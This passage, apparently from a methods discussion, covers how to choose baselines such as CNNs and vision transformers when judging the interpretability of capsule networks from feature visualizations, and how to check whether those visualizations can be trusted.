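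A CNN may also be an outdated baseline, since transformers now do much of what CNNs used to do. In the doctoral thesis *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, Gu (2022) compares capsule networks, CNNs and vision transformers by how many assumptions about images are built into them. Capsule networks have the most and vision transformers the fewest. Gu found that the extra assumptions in capsule networks did not make them perform better than CNNs. SynDaCaTE's results with attention are another reason to include a transformer.

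The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a network for a hospital should compare a capsule network with the best alternative, which may well be a transformer. Finding out what capsules contribute requires a closely matched network, and a CNN built from CapsNet's convolutional layers is much easier to match than a vision transformer. A capsule network with only its routing replaced by attention would be an even closer match.

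The most serious objection is that adding a baseline doesn't make an unreliable method reliable. If feature visualizations can mislead people about one network, they may mislead people about both. Identical settings don't guarantee that the errors cancel out, because the search may go wrong in different ways in each network.

Researchers can check for this by testing each network's pictures separately. Suppose CapsNet's visualizations activate much the same units as real 6s do, while the CNN's activate quite different ones. The CNN's vague ovals would then be poor evidence of how it recognizes a 6, and their contrast with CapsNet's clear digits might reflect a failure of the search. Even if both sets of pictures passed that check, the comparison could not support a claim about interpretability until people had used the pictures to predict how each network responds to real digits.
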